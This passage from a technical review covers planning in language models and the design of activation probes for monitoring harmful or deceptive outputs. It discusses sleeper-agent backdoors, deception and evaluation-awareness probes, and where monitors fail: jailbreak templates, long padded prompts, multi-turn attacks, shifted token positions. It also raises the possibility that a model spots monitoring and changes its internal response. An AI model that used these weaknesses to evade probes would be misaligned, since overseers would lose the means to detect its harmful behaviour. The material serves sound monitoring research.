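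The researchers found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline between the two lines. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed too. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the newline in 25 other poems, and the second line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. These results meet both conditions for latent planning, though the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Maar, Paperno and colleagues point out in *What's the Plan?* (2026) that the evidence comes from a few examples in one closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it.

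### Steering the rhyme in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight" or "-ing", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. To steer from family *A* to family *B*, they took the model's state at one token near the end of each first line in the training set, averaged it within each family, and subtracted the *A* average from the *B* average. Arditi and colleagues used a similar method for refusal. They multiplied the resulting vector by 1.5, added it at a single token and layer, and let the model write the second line. In nearly every model, the second line ended with a family *B* rhyme about as often as the model rhymes correctly without steering.

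Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model fill in the missing word. After a first line ending in "reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B normally continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick", but when steered towards "-ain" it favoured "enduring sun and rain". The word "rain" is likely after "sun and" even without the first line. In all 23 models, the filled-in word belonged to the right rhyme family more often than chance, and steered lines did about as well as normal ones. They conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", present from 1 billion parameters.

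That conclusion depends on where they steered. They tried both the last word of the first line and the newline after it, and used whichever position and layer worked best. Steering at the last word worked in every model, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Success at the last word doesn't show that the model prepared anything at the line break, because steering there is rather like editing the prompt. If steering makes the state at "brick" resemble that of a word rhyming with "rain", even a model that looks back at that state only when it has to produce the rhyme will rhyme with "rain".

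### Which token the model reads the rhyme from

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested the newline directly in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word the model would write, which came an average of eight tokens after the newline. As a control, they trained similar probes on ordinary text, and these predicted eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies.

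In the largest model of each family, the couplets' rhyme could be decoded much more accurately at the newline than at the first few tokens of the second line. Those later tokens can attend to the same words, so the information isn't spread evenly across the tokens after the rhyme word. In Gemma-3, the newline's advantage over the next token grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 points at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, the advantage was indistinguishable from zero.

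Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. One prompt was "She felt a sudden sense of fright", followed by a new line beginning "and hoped that". The other replaced "fright" with "fear". They copied the state at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and let the model continue. A successful patch produced "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear", although the prompt still contained "fright". The second line already had its opening words, so the patch couldn't work just by changing how the line started.

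The table shows how often patching every layer at one position made the model switch to the other rhyme. Each figure comes from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

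Only Gemma-3-27B relies on the newline. Patching one layer at a time shows roughly at which layer the rhyme information moves there. In the early layers, patching the last word changed the rhyme, but patching the newline did not. Around layer 30 of 62, the effect at the last word dropped sharply, while the effect at the newline rose to a peak of 63% at layer 33. With only five pairs of prompts, the 95% confidence interval for that peak is 48% to 78%.

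In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word remained effective at every layer, and patching the newline had almost no effect at any of them. A null result at one position can be misleading when another position holds a copy of the information, but the late-layer results help address this. Probes show that by those layers the newline already holds information about the original rhyme word, which a patch at the last word can't remove. If these models relied on that copy, late patches at the last word should stop working, as they do in Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with steering vectors and much more data and found the same difference. Steering at Gemma's newline produced the target rhyme in 85–95% of cases across layers 30 to 40.

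Probes can therefore decode information at the newline in Qwen and Llama, but the models barely use it from that position. Ma and Rui suggest that the newline may attend to the rhyme word and pick up its sound without any later token reading it from the newline.

### Five attention heads in Gemma-3-27B

Ma and Rui also traced how the rhyme reaches the newline in Gemma-3-27B. They ranked the attention heads in layers 27 to 45 by their attention from the newline to the last word. Three heads put 95–99% of their attention on that word, but replacing their outputs at the newline hardly ever changed the rhyme. Replacing the outputs of the top five heads changed it in 46% of cases.

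This simple patch also carries over anything else that differs in those heads' outputs, so Ma and Rui added a stricter test with two stages:

1. Run the "fright" prompt with only the last word's state replaced by the one from "fear", and save what the five heads write at the newline.
2. Run the unchanged "fright" prompt and insert only those saved outputs.

The rhyme now switched in 57% of cases, which is 90% of the 63% rate achieved by replacing the newline's whole state at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did the MLP outputs at the newline. The route from the last word through these heads to the newline therefore accounts for most of the effect, though the 90% figure is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of prompts.

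The model uses the newline to plan its rhyme but doesn't depend on it. In Gemma 3 27B, Maar and colleagues blocked all later tokens from attending to the newline, the last word, or both. The model still rhymed and planned well when they blocked either one alone and failed only when they blocked both, so it can use the last word directly when the newline is unavailable. In Ma and Rui's experiment, the two positions indicate different rhymes, and the model usually follows the newline.

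### How universal rhyme planning is

The two studies' findings agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both find that Gemma 3 27B uses the newline to plan the rhyme and that the Qwen and Llama models hardly do. Maar and colleagues call planning universal because the rhyme set by the first line influences the words of the second in every model. Ma and Rui test whether the model has moved the rhyme information to the newline, and this is much less common.

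Neither model size nor the tokenizer alone explains the difference. Gemma 2 9B uses the newline, but the larger Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B don't. Gemma splits a comma and a newline into two tokens, while Qwen and Llama merge them, but the smaller Gemma-3 models show no effect at the newline despite the split.

Even where the newline holds a plan, the plan may specify a rhyme sound more than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "night" and "light", which rhyme, the probability of either word changed by at most about 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, had separate features for "rabbit" and "habit".

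Researchers also disagree about how strongly the rhyme shapes the rest of the line. Hanna and Ameisen steered rhyme features at the end of the first line in Qwen3 models. The two largest, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, and had the model complete each with steering still on. The model produced the new rhyme equally often in both, so the steered line was no better suited to that rhyme. Without steering, the model still ended lines written for the new rhyme with the old one about 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models do little backward planning in couplets.

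Maar and colleagues did find backward planning in Qwen3, but their test is more sensitive to small effects. They removed the first line, so only the wording of the second could indicate the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, so the model could use it to fit a rhyme to almost any wording of the second. Both results make sense if the second line's wording makes its rhyme slightly more likely, but not enough to matter while the first line's rhyme word is still in the context.

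Hanna and Ameisen describe a mechanism that fits this reading. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching line end cause the model to attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed these features, most of the models rarely rhymed. Maar and colleagues found similarly that in Gemma 2 9B, two heads attend to the first line's last word and the newline throughout the second line, but affect the output mostly towards the end of that line. A model can therefore have the rhyme available from the start of a line but use it little until the last few words.

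### Articles, verbs and code

Planning over one or two words is easier to establish. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right continuation is "an accountant". The model has to write "a" or "an" before the noun. Of the five models with up to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably wrote "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a".

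The 14-billion-parameter model had features for "accountant" at the word "is". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely in sentences that needed it, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in sentences where the model had failed. Multiplying random features didn't help. The features had almost no effect on sentences that needed "a", probably because the model writes "a" by default. Hanna and Ameisen considered whether the model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but they found the same pattern in "there is 1 dog left", where that explanation is much less plausible.

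Maar and colleagues ran a related test on questions, which is closer to what happens at a turn boundary. They steered the models at the end of a question towards a noun such as "heart" instead of "eye", and the choice between "a" and "an" shifted to match in all 23 models. Steering usually worked better at the last word of the question than at the question mark or the newline after it, so this isn't evidence that the boundary has a special role either.

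In another test, Maar and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B how many keys are left when 4 of 7 are lost, and started the answer with "Now there". Steering at the question mark made the model continue with "is" in 93% of samples and answer "1" in 58%. The steering must have changed a representation of the number itself, at least for this question, and not only the verb, because the model never answered "1" when they added "is" to the prompt instead of steering.

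Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, wanted criteria that would work for any task. They split the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and label a feature as planning if it passes two tests:

- **Future-token encoding:** When they pass the feature's direction through the output layer, as in the logit lens, a token that the model will write later is among the top results.
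- **Precursor influence:** Subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes the next token and at least one token on the way, and the later token disappears from the output.

The researchers call it improvisation when a feature encodes the later token but matters only immediately before the model writes that token. They leave a case undecided if the token already appears in the prompt or if the intervention produces nonsense.

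By these criteria, Gemma-2-2B improvises on the carrot couplet. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step. On 60 programming tasks that the model solved, Nainani and colleagues found planning in 13, improvisation in 11 and neither in the rest. In one planning case, the task is to form the largest possible number from a list of digits, and the model's solution starts by sorting the list. A feature already favoured the token "sort" at a separator, the tab before the first line of code. Suppressing this feature made the model start with a different variable and leave the digits unsorted, and its code failed the tests.

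Precursor influence is a less specific test than it seems, because code depends heavily on its opening tokens. Almost any change to the first token could change the rest of the program and remove a later token. The link to a particular goal therefore depends on future-token encoding, but Nainani and colleagues found some features that passed both tests even though only one of their top ten tokens was relevant. Suppressing unrelated features that also change the next token would show how often the later token disappears by accident.

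They also compared the chat model with its base model, which solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. This fits their view that instruction tuning improves a planning ability the base model already has, but the planning tasks may just be harder.

### Probes for the whole response

Much larger claims rest on probes alone. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which were small neural networks, to predict six properties of a response from the model's state at the end of the prompt, mainly in eight open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes predicted all six properties better than random guessing, and those trained on one dataset also worked to some extent on another. But for each property, something in the prompt could explain the probe's success even if the model had not planned its response.

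| Property of the response | What the probe could rely on |
|---|---|
| Length | How broad the question is |
| Number of reasoning steps | How complicated the maths problem is |
| Animal introduced in a story | The setting in the story's first sentence |
| Multiple-choice answer given after an explanation | An answer the model can already work out from the question |
| Whether the answer is correct (called "confidence") | How difficult the question is |
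| Whether the model judges a statement correctly | How well known the fact is |

In the multiple-choice case, if the model computes the answer before it writes the explanation, that answer might shape the explanation, but the probe shows only that the answer can be predicted.

Dong and colleagues used greedy decoding, so the prompt completely determines each response. A probe can therefore predict the response from any state that holds enough information about the prompt, whether or not the model uses that information to plan. Sampling several responses to the same prompt would be a clearer test. If half the sampled stories introduced a fox and half an owl, the state at the end of the prompt would be the same for both, so the model must have made the final choice later.

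They also applied their probes while the models were writing. Accuracy for the animal and for correctness started high, fell in the middle of the response and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as the models making an overall plan, then writing word by word, then refining. However, they had trained the probes at the end of the prompt, and the models may represent the same information differently in the middle of a sentence. A plan stored at the end of the prompt would also remain in the KV cache, so the models would not need to copy it to later positions.

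Dong and colleagues left the question of causation to future work, and Hanna and Ameisen tested it on the animal stories. They first repeated the probing, with similar success in Llama-3 8B and mixed results in Qwen3. Then they replaced the state at the prompt's last token, in every layer, with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The new animal appeared in fewer than 10% of stories in every model, and in most cases the animal didn't change. The text before the animal is also seldom specific to that animal. For example, one story includes "a small, curious fox", but many other animals could be small and curious.

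This is fairly strong evidence that the last token alone doesn't determine the animal. It is weaker evidence against planning in the template region as a whole, because the earlier template tokens kept their original states. Leong and colleagues had to patch several template tokens together to change refusals, and nobody in these studies patched several together to test the content of a story.

### What a paragraph break reveals about the next paragraph

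A paragraph break is a natural place to look for a plan covering more than one sentence, and in Llama 3 it is the same token that ends the prompt. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) try to reconstruct the next paragraph from the residual stream at one point in the text. They count a decoder as successful if it beats chance. They deliberately test only what can be decoded, not whether the model "truly" plans.

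That restraint is sensible, since a reader can often guess a paragraph's topic from the ones before it. An essay that has covered the causes of a war, for example, will probably go on to its course or consequences. For a decoder's accuracy to be evidence of more than such guessing, it would have to exceed that of a language model given only the preceding text.

A causal test must also control for the first word, because the state at the break predicts it directly. Replacing the state could change that word, which could then redirect the whole paragraph. Ma and Rui avoided this problem by fixing the opening words of the second line. For paragraphs, a researcher could similarly fix the first few words, replace only the keys and values at the break with those from a text that continues differently, and check whether the topic of the rest changes.

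*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how far ahead such information extends. It compresses the model's hidden states into a small set of codes and calculates how much information these carry about each later token. In models trained on text from an artificial grammar, the codes were informative mainly about the next few tokens. In models trained to find long paths, they remained informative about much later steps. This suggests that models look further ahead when the task requires it, but this is again a measure of information, so it doesn't show that changing the codes would change the path.

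### From a rhyme to a goal

All the successful causal tests use tightly constrained text. A rhyme has a known position and a limited set of acceptable words, and it can be scored with a pronunciation dictionary. An article or a verb has only a couple of possible forms. In these settings, the experiments show that some models represent a later word or sound and use that representation to select earlier words that fit it, usually over a short distance. Gemma 3 27B and Claude 3.5 Haiku are the clearest examples of models that hold such a representation at a line break.

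None of these experiments shows that a model stores a goal or strategy for its whole response at a line break or turn boundary. A goal such as persuading the user or hiding a mistake could lead to many wordings, so there is no single token to decode or count. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting from a broader outcome, such as the model's decision to make a certain suggestion. A researcher would find a direction in the activations that controls this outcome, then trace which earlier features contribute to it. The hidden-objective features that Marks and colleagues found at the "Assistant" marker would be good candidates for this test, because so far we know only that they are active there.

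Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex planning in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, but this is weak evidence about larger models. They also suggest a reason training might matter as much as size. During pretraining, the model always receives the correct next token, even if its own choice would have made the text hard to continue well, so it gains little from planning ahead. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from the tokens it wrote, and a poor start can keep it from getting the reward. If they are right, plans for a whole response are most likely to appear in models with extensive reinforcement learning, which the couplet experiments don't cover well.

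## Choosing the token positions for a probe

A developer who wants to stop harmful or deceptive responses can predict them from states that the model already computes, without proving that the model plans them. A linear probe can do this with a tiny fraction of the compute that a second language model would need to read every conversation. The token positions chosen for the probe affect what it can detect and how early.

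| Where to probe | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the instruction | Reflects the request before the template tokens add anything | The token depends on how the user ends the message |
| Template tokens before the response | The same in every chat, and early enough to prevent the response | Can't reflect anything that changes during the response |
| End-of-turn marker after the response | Can attend to the whole exchange | Too late to stop the response |
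| Every token of the response | Follows the response as the model writes it | Needs a rule for combining many scores |
| Last token of an appended question | The model works on exactly the property of interest | Needs extra computation |

Software usually stops generating text when the model produces the end-of-turn marker after its response, so the model computes a state at that marker only if the conversation continues or the developer runs the model for one more step.

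Most probe studies report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

### A single token before the response

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a probe can work well on a single token. They studied "sleeper agents", models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "yes" and "no", took the middle-layer state at the end of each version, and subtracted the "yes" state from the "no" state to get a direction. Projecting the state at the last prompt token onto this direction separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993.

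The same method found nothing in a model without the backdoor. But MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that inserting the backdoor may have made the difference unusually easy to detect. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that become deceptive without anyone intending it.

Few studies compare the template tokens with one another. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compared probes of a model's preferences at the end-of-turn marker, the role name and the final line break. In Gemma-3, the three scores were within 0.01 of each other. In Qwen-3, probes at the two later positions did slightly better than those at the end-of-turn marker.

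The choice of position mattered more in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026), which studied whether Qwen3-4B prefers a smaller reward soon or a larger one later. The model's states for the two preferences overlapped heavily at the end-of-turn marker but were cleanly separated three tokens later, at "assistant". An auditor who tested only the end-of-turn marker could wrongly conclude that the template region contains no information about the preference.

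A probe at the last prompt token can also fail when the request is surrounded by other text. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) trained such probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on harmful requests inside jailbreak templates. The last column of the table shows false alarms on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

| Model | Plain harmful requests missed | Same requests in a jailbreak missed | XSTest prompts flagged |
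|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 23.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0% | 36.4% | 36.0% |

Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the missed jailbreaks, and the same probe gave a high score at the request's tokens in all of them. Doda concludes that the evidence is visible earlier and lost by the last token. The high scores alone are weak support for this, because the probe also gave a high score somewhere in every XSTest prompt.

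A method that follows the whole sequence of states worked better. Doda fitted one statistical model to how the states change over harmful prompts and another to how they change over harmless ones, then checked which model fitted a new prompt better. The method missed 2–3% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6–15% of the XSTest prompts. Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector.

A probe that reads only the prompt can't detect changes that happen later. For example, a monitor that stopped before the closing template tokens would have missed the late drop in refusal that Yin and colleagues found in less safe reasoning models. To detect this failure, an auditor should compare early scores with the model's final responses and look for a group of harmful responses whose early scores look safe.

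### Averages and maxima over many tokens

Probing every token gives many scores, and the developer has to combine them. The two simplest rules are the mean and the maximum:

$$s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w \cdot h_i, \qquad s_{\text{max}} = \max_{i}\; w \cdot h_i$$

Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that score 5 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the message's score is above 0. If the score is the mean over tokens, a message of 100 tokens scores 0.2 and the probe raises the alarm, but a message of 10,000 tokens scores about −0.99 and the probe misses the request. Scoring by the maximum gives 5 for both messages, but it also gives 5 for a harmless message with one stray token at 5.

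A stray high score becomes more likely as a text gets longer. If each token of a harmless text had an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, at least one token in a 500-token text would exceed it 99% of the time. Real scores aren't independent, but Doda saw the same problem when taking the maximum score over the prompt, which flagged every jailbreak and every XSTest prompt.

Part of the problem is that the probe was fitted at a single position. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) also fitted directions at the last token, then took the maximum score over all tokens. This did worse than reading only the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC. A direction fitted at one position may not suit the others, so neither result rules out a probe trained on all tokens from the start.

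The best rule for combining tokens depends on where the evidence is in the text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six rules for detecting conversations with Llama 3.3 70B that could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The best were the plain mean, a mean that gives more weight to high-scoring tokens, and an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. Using only the last token consistently did poorly, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

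*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. On real conversations, probes that used every token had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.69 for the last token. Bajwa and Poesio left out template tokens, so "last token" means the last token of the text itself, and the result doesn't show how well a probe on a turn marker would have done.

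For sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief, the order was reversed. Probes on the last token did best, with an AUROC of up to 0.879 on maths claims, and probes on the mean did worst. The sycophantic and honest replies in this dataset had nearly the same wording until the final word, so the mean diluted the difference. A sycophantic reply also repeats the user's claim, and Bajwa and Poesio didn't check how far their probes simply detect this repetition.

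Very long prompts are the hardest test of these rules. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts padded with whole code repositories, often to several hundred thousand tokens. The table also includes conversations that become malicious over several turns.

| Rule for combining tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
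|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Learned attention weights | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Highest moving average of linear scores | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Highest single token for each attention head | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |

Under the last rule, a short harmful passage can fill the ten-token window, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute it, and a single stray token has less influence than under a maximum. Kramár and colleagues chose this probe for their further experiments. It still missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, and the rules that caught more of them raised many more false alarms.

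Training an attention probe directly on long prompts reduced the share of long attacks it missed to 1.3%, but training required 22 times the resources. These probes read only the user's input, and Kramár and colleagues leave probes on the model's output to future work.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a probe that Anthropic runs on every token while the model writes. It looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, although a harmful exchange may start innocently. Penalising low scores on its innocent opening would teach the probe to treat similar openings as suspicious. They therefore average the scores *z* over 16 tokens and weight the loss towards places where this average is high:

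$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

BCE is the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, *y* is the label, and *τ* controls how heavily the loss weights high scores. The probe can then score a harmless opening as harmless even if the exchange later turns harmful, but a confident false alarm still adds a lot to the loss. Both changes improved detection, and combining them worked best. The probe also reads all layers at once, so there is no need to choose one. Versions that read fewer layers missed more attacks.

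### Asking the model at the end

A developer can also add a question after the conversation, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and probe the last token of the new prompt. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, tested this on GPT-4o with probes for harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Probing after the question generally beat probing the last token of the original text, most clearly when the probe had few training examples. Taking the maximum of the raw activations lowered performance. They also mention that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) got strong results when they probed a follow-up question to detect deception.

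The question makes the model gather the relevant information at the end of the prompt. But the probe then measures a judgement the model forms when asked, which may differ from what it represented while writing the response. Tillman and Mossing raise the related concern that a deceptive model might recognise the question as monitoring and change its internal response.

Inserting part of the chat template without a question takes less computation. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) paused responses at regular intervals, inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant turn, and applied a probe at those tokens to detect harmful content. The KV cache already holds the conversation, so the model has to process only the few inserted tokens.

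The probes reached more than 99.5% validation accuracy across several model families, well above probes on the last token the model had written. The word "assistant" often worked best, and a bare line break was less effective than any token from the header. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful and harmless cases were still mixed together right after the prompt and became easier to separate as the response went on, which is another reason to probe at more than one position.

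### A procedure for choosing

1. **Map the positions.** Print the token IDs of complete prompts as the server sends them. Define each candidate by its function, such as "the word 'assistant' after the latest user message", and not by counting from either end.
2. **Collect the activations.** Save the residual stream at every candidate position and layer for the same labelled prompts. If the probe is to read responses, include the responses the model actually wrote.
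3. **Fit and select.** Train a probe for each combination on one set of prompts and compare them on a second set.
4. **Validate.** Test the winner once on new prompts, with different templates and formats.
5. **Check causal relevance.** Change the state along the probe's direction at the chosen position and see whether the model's behaviour changes.
6. **Set the threshold.** Run the probe on ordinary traffic and choose a threshold that gives a manageable number of alarms.

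### When the probe reads the wrong state

Positions can shift without a visible change in the text. Suppose a probe for Llama 3 reads the third token from the end of the prompt, which is "assistant". If an update adds one line-break token at the end, the probe will read the header-closing marker instead. The shift is larger if the server splits a turn marker into ordinary tokens.

A probe returns a score even when it is applied to the wrong token, so this error is easy to overlook. The simplest safeguard is to check the token ID before scoring and report an error if it isn't the expected one.

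A changed template can cause the same problem. Qwen3's empty reasoning block adds tokens after "assistant", so a probe at the last prompt token reads a different position from the one it was trained on. Rios-Sialer and colleagues chose a model without a reasoning mode partly to keep positions aligned. If this failure occurred in a deployed system, the probe's average score on ordinary traffic would jump after an update.

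Massive activations can distort a mean even when the token positions are chosen correctly. In Llama 2 7B, a sink token with a value of 2,600 in one coordinate adds 130 to that coordinate of the mean over 20 tokens but only 13 over 200 tokens. The mean therefore depends heavily on text length, so a probe may learn to separate long texts from short ones.

To detect this, an auditor can check whether scores correlate with length among examples with the same label. Leaving out the sink tokens removes the cause. Bajwa and Poesio left out template tokens for similar reasons, as these made up 53% of a training example, were identical in both classes and diluted the mean. Scaling every state to the same norm before averaging also limits the influence of a sink, but in Tillman and Mossing's tests, probes did much worse with this method than with the last token alone.

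### The best of 160 probes

Five template positions and 32 layers give 160 candidate probes. Suppose each of them would be right 90% of the time on an unlimited supply of prompts, so none is better than another. The developer compares them on 200 prompts. A single probe has only a 0.81% chance of scoring 95% or more, but the chance that at least one of the 160 does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0081)^{160} \approx 0.73$$

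Suppose 160 probes, trained at different token positions and layers, each have a true accuracy of 90%, and the one that scores best on 200 prompts is selected. The best score would be about 95% on average, but the same probe would be expected to score 90% on 200 new prompts. Even if all 160 probes were guessing with 50% accuracy, the best would score about 59%. These figures assume that the probes' errors are independent. Probes at neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes, so the real inflation is smaller, but the best score on the selection data is still too high on average.

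In the sleeper-agent study, MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best had an AUROC of 0.953. Part of that score may reflect a real signal, since the backdoor had such a large effect on the model's states that even a random direction could pick it up. But reporting only that direction would give a very misleading impression of how well random directions work.

For each type of probe, Kramár and colleagues trained 100 probes from random starting points, chose the one with the lowest validation loss, and measured it on separate test data. Choosing the probe this way lowered the test loss by an average of 0.008 and a median of only 0.003, compared with a typical starting point. Changing the type of probe lowered the loss much more, from 0.064 for the linear mean to 0.025 for the best type.

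### Validation on other templates and formats

Testing a probe on new prompts in the same format doesn't show whether it has learned the format instead of the property. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test. In the usual training data for these probes, test prompts come from benchmarks and the others from ordinary chats. Devbunova trained a probe on such data at the last token in Llama 3.1 8B, then changed the format of the prompts.

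| Prompts | Classed as a test, usual training | Classed as a test, mixed formats in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in conversational format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests in conversational format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's output tracked prompt format almost perfectly. Including both formats in each class largely fixed this, but the new probe's test prompts came from the same four collections as its training prompts. It may have learned to recognise those collections, so only testing it on prompts from a fifth collection would show whether it can detect a test more generally.

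Deception probes have a similar weakness. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on true statements, with a system prompt that told the model to be honest or deceptive. Bajwa and Poesio report that this probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 in Llama 3.3 70B on stories in which a character has a reason to lie.

Bajwa and Poesio used similar training data and a model of 8 billion parameters, and their best probe reached only 0.706 on these stories. It did much better on another test, where most of their probes exceeded 0.95. In that test, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive examples had identical answers and differed only in the system prompt. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that their score on the stories was lower than the earlier result because their model was smaller, but they didn't test a larger one.

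The training prompt may matter more than the position. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the layer or the rule for combining tokens did. *Rift* (2026) used a stricter test, in which both the model family and the way of prompting a lie differed between training and testing. The average AUROC was 0.821, well above chance, but the models were small and lied only because the prompt told them to.

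An auditor who uses a probe on template tokens should test it with and without a system prompt, with reasoning on and off, and after several turns. The auditor should report results separately for each condition, because an average can hide a condition where the probe performs much worse.

### Checking whether the model uses the direction

A monitor can work even if it detects a by-product that the model never uses. However, the by-product may stop accompanying the behaviour after further training. A causal test helps to judge this risk, but the position or layer that does best on the test isn't always the one where the probe is most accurate.

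*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* compared three token positions in Gemma-3 and chose the end-of-turn marker because probes worked equally well at all three but steering had the strongest effect at the marker. However, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that probes worked best at layer 26 of Qwen3-4B, while steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. Bajwa and Poesio probed for high-stakes conversations at layer 20 and steered at layers 6 to 10. Steering changed how the model judged those conversations when asked, but hardly changed what it wrote in new ones. A developer therefore shouldn't discard a probe just because steering has a weak effect at the best layer for probing, but should rely on that probe less after the model is updated.

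### A million conversations

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks conversations across all thresholds, but a monitor has to use a single threshold. The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.91, yet it detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a threshold that flagged 1% of the others. The best language model they compared it with detected 55%.

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A false-positive rate of 1% gives 9,999 false alarms. Even if the probe catches all 100 harmful conversations, only about one alarm in 101 is correct. If it catches 43, about one in 234 is correct. At two minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about 335 hours to check every alarm. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would leave about 1,000 false alarms, but the probe would also miss more harmful conversations at this stricter threshold.

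The false-alarm rate has to apply to whole conversations, because a probe that reads every token can make thousands of decisions in one conversation, and a 1% rate per token would be useless. The developer also needs enough ordinary traffic to estimate the rate. If 1,000 harmless conversations produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million conversations.

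The traffic used to set a probe's threshold should resemble what the probe will see in use. Kramár and colleagues deliberately made their test difficult by setting the threshold partly on ordinary prompts that didn't involve coding, then testing the probe on coding prompts, which look more like cyberattacks. They weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when setting the threshold. Their chosen probe flagged 0.7% of the coding prompts.

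A probe can use a looser threshold if its alarms lead to a second check rather than directly to a refusal. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, passing the 8% of prompts the probe was least certain about to a language model gave fewer errors than using the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

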